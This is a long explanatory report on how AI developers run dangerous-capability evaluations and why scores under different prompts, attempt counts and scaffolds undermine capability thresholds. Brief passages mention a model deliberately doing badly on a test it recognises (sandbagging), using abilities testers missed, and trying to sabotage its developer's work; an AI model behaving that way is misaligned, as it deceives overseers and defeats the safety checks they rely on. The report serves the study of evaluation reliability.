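# Differences in how AI developers test dangerous capabilities, and the credibility of capability thresholds

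## Capability thresholds and the conditions under which models are tested

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example in biology, cyberattacks or automated AI research. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release. Many have also published a safety framework, a policy on severe risks that says what the company will do once a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Whether a model appears to have reached the threshold depends on the model itself, how the tester prompts it, how many tries it gets, what software surrounds it and how much computing it may use. Developers make these choices differently and describe them in varying detail, so outsiders struggle to interpret the scores or judge how far they can rely on the commitments tied to them.

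Testers cannot directly measure the harm a model could cause. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the ideal experiment for chemical and biological weapons. Determined people with no relevant training would get time, money, basic equipment and the model, a control group would get everything except the model, and testers would compare how many in each group managed to produce and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers substitute safer and cheaper tasks, such as laboratory work on a pathogen that cannot spread between people, or written questions about biology and chemistry.

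*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the usual procedure for testing dangerous capabilities into four steps. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks to stand in for the harmful ones, try to get the model to do the proxy tasks, and trigger an action, such as withholding release, if it succeeds. If the model fails, the developer infers that it lacks the dangerous ability. That inference is sound only if a dangerous model would have passed those tasks and the evaluators got this model to perform as well as it could.

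The proxies vary considerably in cost and realism. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three common approaches in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. A relative assessment compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe enough. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts think novices lack and would need to make a weapon, such as carrying out laboratory protocols. In a threat simulation, people attempt a harmless version of a large part of an attack scenario, with and without the model's help.

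Developers publish the results in a system card, or model card, released with the model. Anthropic (2023) promised cards describing each significant new model's capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses. California has since made part of this a legal duty. Senate Bill 53, excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they deploy a new frontier model. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also issues a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models together and weighs their abilities against the protections around them.

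### The if-then form

A safety framework is mainly a conditional promise. If a model has a given capability, the developer will have specified safeguards in place, and will delay release or further training if they are not ready. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or theft of the model, or harmful behaviour by it.

The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may offer such a model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting the advice. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and all a thief would need to run the model) where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

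Commitments tied to capability thresholds are attractive partly for political reasons. People who expect a model to cross the threshold within a year and people who think none ever will can sign the same commitment, because it requires little more than testing until one does. But for those who expect such a model soon, the commitment is worth very little if the tests don't reliably show when a model has crossed the threshold.

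OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. One way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to be able to plan a new kind of attack on well-defended systems and carry it out from start to finish, when a person has told it only the broad aim. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models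 to do so. OpenAI had introduced the safeguards more than three weeks earlier because it could not rule the ability out.

Anthropic adopted the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The company credited the idea to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR. Anthropic loosely modelled the policy's levels on the biosafety levels for work with dangerous pathogens, and committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models became too capable for its precautions. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, whose first version left the choice of safeguards at each level to case-by-case judgement.

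In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to write policies of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR had counted twelve published policies: those three and others from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. Seven of those nine also say that the company will try to bring out a model's full abilities when it tests, but Magic's and xAI's do not. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the frameworks also served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Companies are still revising their policies. Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026, and in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its own.

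### Evaluation settings

A test score depends on the model, the tasks and the evaluation settings. The settings are everything the tester chooses apart from the model's weights and the tasks, and there are six settings to keep track of.

- The prompt is the text the model receives with each task, including any instructions and any solved examples placed before the question (few-shot prompting).
- The number of attempts is how many times the model may try each task; pass@k is the share of tasks it solves at least once in k attempts.
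- The scaffold, or harness, is the software that runs the model as an agent, with tools, memory and repeated turns.
- Tools are the programs the model can operate through the scaffold, such as a web browser or an environment for running code.
- The budget caps the computing, text, time or money the model may spend on a task.
- Scoring is the rule that turns the model's output into a number, including what happens to partial answers and refusals.

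The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as METR excerpts it, lists most of these as things a tester should adjust, along with fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so strictly it produces a different model. The same is true of a helpful-only model, which a developer has trained or adjusted not to refuse so that refusals do not hide what it can do. A reader of a system card therefore needs to know which version the developer tested as well as the settings.

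Test results also depend on the type of access. OpenAI notes that its cybersecurity results for Astra reflect the abilities available through Daybreak Blue, a restricted programme for defensive security work, and not the default product.

### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do on a task, can have a very large effect on test results. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on a test called CyberSecEval 2. In the original evaluation, the model exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error in software. Project Naptime, an effort by Google security researchers, then put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

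A little notation helps here. Let S(M, c) be the score of model M under settings c. Let R(M) be the highest score that M reaches under any settings a realistic attacker or user could arrange. Then:

elicitation gap = R(M) − S(M, c)

A threshold T triggers a response when S(M, c) ≥ T.

If a realistic attacker could have built something like the Naptime scaffold, then R(M) for GPT-4 Turbo on this test was 100%, and the original evaluation understated it by 95 percentage points. The new scaffold accounts for 66 of those points and the extra attempts for the other 29. No developer had tied a threshold to this test, but with the same weights, the model would have scored below a 50% threshold in the original evaluation and above it with the new scaffold and extra attempts.

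Nobody can observe R(M). A success proves that the model can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that the tester did not find the right approach. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit, so tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. OpenAI accepts much of this in its framework, which treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound.

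R(M) also depends on which attacker the developer has in mind. In 2023, Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if it already had the ability or could gain it through techniques such as fine-tuning and scaffolding for less than 1% of its total training cost. OpenAI, in the wording that METR reproduces, aims to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract. It tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest-capability settings and with the best scaffolds available. Google DeepMind refers more loosely to "appropriate scaffolding" to reflect the systems that people will likely build with the model. Two developers could therefore follow their own policies faithfully and still aim at different values of R(M).

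R(M) can also rise after release, because outsiders keep building better scaffolds for released models. Anthropic allowed for this in its first policy by testing every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power that would have been needed to train the model without improvements in technique). If a deployed model turned out to be more capable than it had appeared in tests, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

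Tests can also produce scores higher than any attacker could reach, because the tester may have a helpful-only model, fine-tuning access or tools that no outsider can get. Barnett and Thiergart consider this advantage the best hope for testing misuse risk, since evaluators then only need to outperform the attackers. The advantage disappears if somebody steals the weights, and a well-funded state may match the evaluators' skill in any case.

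They see no comparable solution for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative. Such a model isn't limited to what a human attacker could get it to do. It might use abilities that no tester managed to draw out, or deliberately do badly on a test it recognises, which researchers call sandbagging.

Developers can leave room for error by setting T below the level they consider dangerous. Suppose a model is dangerous once R(M) reaches D, and the developer sets T = D − b, where b is a safety buffer. The test misses a dangerous model only if S(M, c) < T while R(M) ≥ D, which requires an elicitation gap larger than b. A buffer therefore works as long as it is wider than the gap, and a careless test with a wide buffer may protect better than a careful test with no buffer. Anthropic set its original buffer at a factor of six in effective compute. That factor is hard to convert into points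 on a test, and it is hard to say whether the buffer would have covered a jump like the one Project Naptime produced.

### Under-measurement and incomparability

Critics of capability testing often conflate two complaints. One is under-measurement, where a developer's score is too far below R(M). The other is incomparability, where two developers' scores differ because their test settings differ.

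Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally capable models, with R at 60% for both on the same set of tasks. Suppose also that both have a threshold of 50% and that a gap of up to 10 points is tolerable.

| Settings | A's score | B's score | A's gap | B's gap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use one attempt and no tools | 30% | 30% | 30 | 30 | Under-measurement only |
| Each uses a different, well-built scaffold | 58% | 52% | 2 | 8 | Incomparability only |

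In the first row, a reader who compares the two system cards correctly concludes that the models are equally capable, but both thresholds fail because an attacker could reach 60% and neither company has responded. In the second row, both thresholds work, but the reader wrongly concludes that A's model is more dangerous. If the threshold had been 55%, the six-point difference would also have put two equally capable models on opposite sides of it.

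The general relation is a line of arithmetic. Write G for each developer's elicitation gap:

A's score − B's score = [R(A) − R(B)] − [G(A) − G(B)]

Threshold decisions are less reliable when there is a large gap between a model's measured and actual capability, and comparisons between two models are less reliable when their gaps differ. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to apply prompting techniques consistently across the models they compare, repeat runs with varied prompts, and test models at similar stages of development. Following this advice removes the differences in settings that this report calls incomparability. The gaps may still be unequal, since a shared scaffold may suit one model better than another.

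The two problems also need different remedies. A developer can reduce under-measurement on its own by spending more on elicitation, but comparability requires at least two developers to use the same settings, or to report them fully enough for someone else to correct for the difference. One developer's extra effort can even make the comparison worse. Suppose that, starting from the first row of the table, A improves its testing and reports 58% while B stays at 30%. A's threshold now works as intended, but A's model looks almost twice as capable as B's when the two are equally capable. A company that tests more thoroughly than its competitors may therefore suffer a worse reputation and delayed releases.

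According to the policy text that METR reproduces, at least one developer, the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, presumes that its model is below a capability threshold if the model scores lower on relevant open benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold. If G42 ran those benchmarks with a weaker scaffold or fewer attempts than the other organisation did, its model could score lower, and so be presumed below the threshold, even if it were the more capable of the two.

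## Prompts, worked examples and number of attempts

On 6 December 2023 Google announced Gemini Ultra, its most capable model at the time, and reported that it scored 90.0% on MMLU, a test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, called Gemini Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on the test. On its product page, Google compared the score with 89.8% for the experts and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google warned in a footnote that evaluations of earlier models "use different prompting techniques".

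GPT-4's prompt included five solved questions (5-shot prompting), and the model gave one answer. Gemini Ultra generated 32 separate chains of thought, or written reasoning, for every question. If enough of them agreed, Google took their answer; otherwise it used the answer the model rated likeliest without any written reasoning. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), has results for both models under both settings, and an appendix adds two more settings.

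| Setting | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 |
| Five solved examples (5-shot) | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 |
| 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 |
| 32 chains of thought, with the fallback | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra |

For its headline, Google compared Gemini Ultra's score from the bottom row with GPT-4's from the 5-shot row, which gave Gemini Ultra a lead of 3.6 points. Its lead was 2.75 points when both scores came from the bottom row, and GPT-4 led by 2.7 when both came from the 5-shot row. The fallback rule added five points to Gemini Ultra's score and nothing to GPT-4's, so the ranking depended on a detail of the procedure even when both models were tested the same way.

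OpenAI's partner Microsoft replied on 12 December with *Steering at the Frontier*, which reported 90.10% for GPT-4. It used a modified version of Medprompt, a procedure Microsoft researchers had developed for medical questions. Medprompt finds similar solved questions for each new question, has the model reason in writing, and repeats the question with the answer options reordered before taking the majority answer. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five rounds and 89.56% with twenty. To get past Google's score, the researchers added some simpler prompts and a rule for combining the answers. The rule relied on confidence scores that the public could not then get from GPT-4. The final score beat Google's by 0.06 points, or about ten questions.

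Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* objected that Microsoft couldn't know what Gemini Ultra would score with the same prompts, because Microsoft had no access to the model. Safety testers have the same difficulty, since a developer can usually run its own test procedure only on the public version of a competitor's model, with the refusals left in.

OpenAI made a similar comparison when it released GPT-4o in 2024. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan found that the company had compared GPT-4o's MMLU score of 88.7%, achieved with chain of thought, to scores that other models had achieved without it. Under the other models' settings, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI disclosed its own use of chain of thought in a caption but did not make clear that the other models had not used it.

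Developers wanted high scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, they have a commercial incentive to score low, because a high score can delay a release. If there had been a threshold at 85% on MMLU, Google could have stayed below it by reporting a conventional 5-shot result for Gemini Ultra.

### Solved examples and reasoning models

The number of solved examples in a prompt (the shot count) mattered in 2023 partly because models needed them to work out what the tester wanted. The examples show the format of the answer and, if they include the working, how to reason towards it. Developers have since trained reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before answering, so these models need such examples less.

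In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), the Microsoft team behind Medprompt, tested OpenAI's o1-preview on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It scored 96.0% with no examples in the prompt, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 Turbo with the full Medprompt procedure. Adding five examples lowered o1-preview's score, but taking the majority answer over repeated runs still raised it on every benchmark they tried.

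The Chinese developer DeepSeek found the same with its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and advises users simply to describe the problem and the output they want. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for South-East Asia, offers a possible explanation. Three solved examples lowered scores in mathematics and science, although they helped most models with question answering and summarising. The examples gave answers without steps, and the researchers suspect that models copied this format and left out reasoning they would otherwise have done.

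Worked examples often change the results of strong current models only slightly, for better or worse. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), three examples changed GPT-5's accuracy by less than a point at each level of reasoning effort, while raising the effort from low to high without examples added about three and a half points. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), a text classification benchmark, four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's results by 1 to 3%, and often improved those of the much smaller Qwen3-8B by more than 10%.

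Examples can still matter a lot when the tester switches reasoning off or limits it severely. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes a task in which models track positions on a graph. The researchers set reasoning to low or none and capped replies at 16 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which left no room to reason in writing. GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 examples, and the other closed models also benefited. A developer that tests only a fast, low-reasoning configuration without examples could miss an ability that examples would reveal.

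Giving every model the same number of worked examples also favors some models over others. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that the best number across five models ranged from none, for two of Meta's Llama models, to eight, for GPT-4o-mini.

Readers often can't tell how many worked examples a developer included in its prompts. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) found in *EvalCards* that published results frequently omit the prompting method. In their one-page summary of one open model's results, the scores came from prompts with 3, 4, 6, 8 or 15 examples, depending on the benchmark, and a few came from prompts with none.

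### Sampling error

Testers word their instructions differently even when none of them uses worked examples. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared four implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. All four use the same questions and answer options, but only two tell the model to think step by step. Their default temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses its words, are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

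Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw about as much variation when it repeated the same implementation.

A short calculation shows why. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

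√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 77%, the middle of the range, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23/198), or about 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 83%. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only if the gap exceeds about 8 points. A test would need around 380 questions to distinguish 74% from 80% by this standard.

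MMLU has so many questions that the same formula gives a standard error of about 0.3 points. Chance could explain the 0.2-point gap between Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 in the top row of the table, but it is very unlikely to explain the gaps in the other rows.

The formula treats the questions as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty:

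variance of the score = (V + W)/n

V is the variance in difficulty between questions, and W is the average variance in the model's answers to the same question. Asking each question K times and averaging the results divides W by K but leaves V unchanged. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

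A tester can detect smaller differences between two models by comparing their results question by question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a model solves about half of them, a second model's score must differ by 11 points to pass the usual 5% test of significance. Matching the results and averaging over repeated runs reduces that to between 2 and 4 points. An outsider can do this only if both developers publish results for each question, not just overall percentages in their system cards.

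Some testers set the temperature to zero to try to remove the randomness. Miller advises against this because it can change the score. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions. At normal temperature, the model scores 67% on average. At zero, it always gives its more likely answer and scores 75% on average.

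Many dangerous-capability evaluations have far fewer than 198 items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that the usual error bars, which are based on the central limit theorem, tend to understate uncertainty dramatically on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They can also understate it when questions are related. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he allowed for the overlap.

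Ordinary error bars also leave out variation from the tester's choice of settings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows by simulation that variation from the prompt, the temperature and the choice of grading model does not shrink as a test gets longer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by Messing that typical testing pipelines report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. To find out how much its prompt affects the result, a developer has to try several reasonable prompts and look at the spread.

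The choice of statistical test also matters. OpenAI studied whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, dividing the work into five stages. Chan reports that access to the model improved the experts' performance at every stage, and that the effect is statistically significant when the stages are added together. OpenAI instead treated the stages as five separate tests, applied a correction that made significance harder to reach for each one, and reported no significant effect. Such corrections reduce false alarms, which is sensible in most research, but in a safety test a missed danger may well do more harm than a false alarm.

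### Lost and cut-off answers

Outside testers often reach an open-weight model through a company that hosts it, known as an API provider. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, four times each, and changed nothing else. Scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers rejected requests because they had received too many. Others returned empty or incomplete answers, sometimes because their length limits were lower than advertised. For this comparison, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and marked the question wrong if they still failed.

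A cut-off answer can easily be mistaken for a lack of ability. The larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA-Diamond properly, so Epoch AI excluded several providers that allowed fewer. Another provider never received the instruction about how much reasoning to do, so the model performed the same at its low, medium and high settings. The Chinese developer MiniMax has reported a difference of 23 percentage points on the tau-bench benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

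Most of these faults lower scores, and they affect newer models more than established ones. Outside tests are therefore especially likely to understate what a model can do in the first weeks after its release, when they would be most useful for checking the developer's safety claims.

Blocked answers have a similar effect. The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT, says study* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University measured Gemini Pro, a smaller model than Ultra, at 64.1% on MMLU with five examples, while Google had reported 71.8%. The researchers marked an answer wrong when Google's safety filters blocked it, which may explain part of the gap. Questions about pathogens or cyberattacks are likely to trigger such filters far more often.

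### Counting attempts

Testers who let a model try more than once have several ways to turn the attempts into a score.

- Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is the average result of a single attempt.
- Majority voting takes the most common answer from several attempts and marks only that one.
- Best-of-n picks one of n attempts by some rule, such as the model's own confidence, and marks only that one.

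Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. Majority voting and best-of-n don't require this, and they usually give lower scores. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) measured the difference on HumanEval with Codex-S, an early OpenAI programming model. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it solved 44.5% when the researchers submitted only the attempt with the highest model confidence, and 77.5% when they counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed its tests.

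Majority voting can also produce a large gain. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 71.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition, and 86.7% with voting. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1*, lists 77.9% for a single attempt. Voting helps only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. It suits questions with short answers but is of little use for exploits, because two working programs rarely look the same.

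The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to run k attempts on each task and see whether any succeeds, but the result can vary a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues therefore made a larger number of attempts, n, and counted the successes, s. Their estimate for one task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − s, k) is the number of ways to choose k failed attempts. The fraction is the chance that k attempts chosen at random all failed. The score is the average of the estimate over all tasks.

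Suppose a model succeeds once in ten attempts and the tester wants pass@5. A random five of the ten will include the success half the time, so the estimate is 50%. Calculating 1 − 0.9⁵ from the observed success rate of 10% gives 41%. Chen and colleagues show that this second method is biased. Its estimates are too low on average, so a developer that used it would tend to understate the model's ability.

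The choice of k can decide whether a model reaches a threshold. For example, a model might take a test of 40 tasks in which attempts are independent. Its chance of success per attempt is 0.9 on 10 of the tasks, 0.3 on another 10, and 0.02 on the remaining 20.

| Tasks | Chance per attempt | Expected solved, one attempt | Expected solved, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 9.7 |
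| 20 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| All 40 | | 12.4 (31%) | 23.4 (58%) |

If the threshold is 50%, the model is well below it on pass@1, crosses it at the fifth attempt and is above it on pass@10. Most of the gain comes from the middle group, tasks that the model can do but not reliably. With 100 attempts it would solve 93% of the test, including most of the tasks on which a single attempt almost always fails.

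Extra attempts can also help one model more than another. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists HumanEval results for two versions of Meta's Code Llama. The larger version led on pass@1, with 48.8% to 43.3%. The smaller version, which had extra training in Python programming, scored slightly higher on pass@10, with 77.4% to 76.8%.

The best temperature also depends on k, the number of attempts. For one Codex model it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied and only one has to work. A developer that uses a low temperature throughout will gain less from the additional attempts.

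### Matching attempts to the attacker

A sensible k depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success and on the consequences of each failure. Someone looking for a flaw in widely used software can install a copy, run every exploit the model writes and keep whichever works. Each failure uses little computing and alerts nobody. For this attacker, pass@k with a large k is the right measure, and pass@1 could severely understate the danger. For Codex-S, the two figures would be 77.5% and 37.7% respectively.

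By contrast, each attempt to grow a pathogen with a model's help uses up laboratory time and materials, and a failed culture may not show which step went wrong. The model can produce a hundred versions of the protocol, but a novice has no easy way to find the good one. Pass@1, or best-of-n with a poor method of selection, comes closer to what such an attacker could achieve. A model trying to sabotage its developer's work might also get very few tries, if one failure is enough to expose it.

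Many attacks have several steps, and the attacker may be able to check whether some of them worked. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, an attacker who learns the outcome only at the end has about a 3% chance of succeeding in one run. An attacker who can check every step and try it up to ten times has a more than 99% chance of completing all five. A developer that records only whether the model completed the whole sequence would miss this difference, so it helps to score the steps separately as well.

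Measuring success at a high k, such as pass@10, can give early warning even when the attacker gets few tries. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts already has the ability to some degree, and better prompts or a little more training may make it succeed reliably.

Allowing too many attempts makes the results misleading. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing would score 94% on pass@10, because the tester uses the answer key to find the right attempt. Pass@k makes sense for tasks where a lucky guess is very unlikely, and it is most informative about real danger when the attacker would have a similar way to check attempts. Developers use different numbers of attempts in their dangerous-capability tests. If each published pass@1 together with results at several values of k, readers could pick the figure that suits the threat they are considering.

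### Few trials and missing tasks

Two developers that both report pass@1 may have made very different numbers of attempts. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), the tests of the programming model StarCoder used 200 attempts per problem for open models and 20 for models available only through an API. Both numbers can produce an unbiased score, but a score from 20 attempts is noisier.

With very few attempts, a tester can't tell a low success rate from zero. In the 40-task example, a task with a 2% chance of success would produce ten straight failures 82% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, and a hundred failures in a hundred attempts with a rate as high as about 3%. An attacker who can make thousands of attempts is nearly certain to succeed at least once even at 3%.

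Luck matters most when the threshold is close to the true score. If the threshold in that example were 35% on pass@1, the model, whose true score is 31%, would still reach it about one time in four if the developer ran each task once. The developer could then rerun the test and report only the lower result, and readers would not know about the first run.

Testers also sometimes fail to run every task. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, because of trouble with the computing infrastructure. If a model solved 334 of the 477 (70%), its score on the full test would be between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the 23 missing problems it would have solved. This uncertainty affects comparisons with another developer's score on all 500 problems, but not comparisons between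 models on the same 477. The missing problems could matter more if they were unusually hard to set up because they involved large or complicated software.

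## Scaffolds, tools and computing budget

A language model on its own only produces text. To find out whether it can repair software or break into a network, a tester needs a scaffold that turns some of the text into actions. The scaffold sends the model the task, some instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with its reasoning and a request, such as a command to run. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on tokens, time or turns. When the conversation gets too long for the model to read at once, many scaffolds replace the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction.

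ReAct is little more than this loop. METR uses it for many of its measurements, along with Triframe, which adds several steps before each action. In Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several others each propose an action, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated proposal. Triframe therefore applies a kind of best-of-n selection to each action, which uses more tokens.

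Codex and Claude Code are products that OpenAI and Anthropic sell to programmers. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a main loop, but the model can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. Both give the model much longer instructions than ReAct or Triframe do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each company has tuned its product for its own models.

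Small details of a scaffold can decide whether a model passes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a programming benchmark, compares three scaffolds, one of which stops any command that runs for more than 30 seconds. The other two have no such limit, but they gave the models a different copy of the program Node from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, a model rebuilt part of the software with the wrong copy and the grader crashed. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds and found that both models tended to fail in the same way in a given scaffold. In one scaffold they idled until time ran out, and in another they had trouble checking their work or used up their turns.

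### Large differences between scaffolds

Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairs to real software, by up to 11 percentage points. The score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, moved by up to 15 points. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up such a test.

Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits on 12 February 2026, and the scores of the models it retested rose significantly, according to the change log in its *SWE-bench Verified*. Because all three changed at once, nobody can tell how much the scaffold contributed to the rise. Epoch AI's default graph now leaves out the earlier results.

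The scaffold mattered more in a case from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models on the same benchmarks with the same scaffolds. One of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the standard scaffold HAL built for this benchmark. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told HAL that the model did far better in Claude Code. HAL's team checked this and reported its findings in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* in December 2025.

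| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% | about −9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

The team also found that some correct answers had been marked wrong because of grading errors. Fixing these errors and dropping one task that had become impossible raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. Most of the errors had gone unnoticed while models were too weak to reach the correct answers.

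CORE-Bench has only 45 tasks, so the usual standard error for a score near 50% is more than 7 points. The fall of about four tasks for Opus 4.1 could easily be chance, unlike the rise of 16 tasks for Opus 4.5. Anthropic's newer model, Opus 4.5, scored below Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent but about 36 points above it in Claude Code.

The developer's own product isn't always the best scaffold. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, lists results for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. The model scored 58.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA, a scaffold from the South Korean company KRAFTON. On SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored higher in Claude Code (55.4%) than in the standard scaffold (45.9%), according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

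### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Critics suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds made this figure too low, given how much work had gone into Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR published a direct test. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same tasks it had already used to measure Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

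METR made a few changes so that the products could run unattended. It added messages telling the model how many tokens it had left, and retried requests that timed out. It then read through tasks on which a product had done much worse than METR's scaffold, to look for technical faults. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. It also checked all the runs for cheating.

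METR compared the time horizons using the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results and repeats the calculation on each one. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe did better in most samples, but not often enough to rule out chance.

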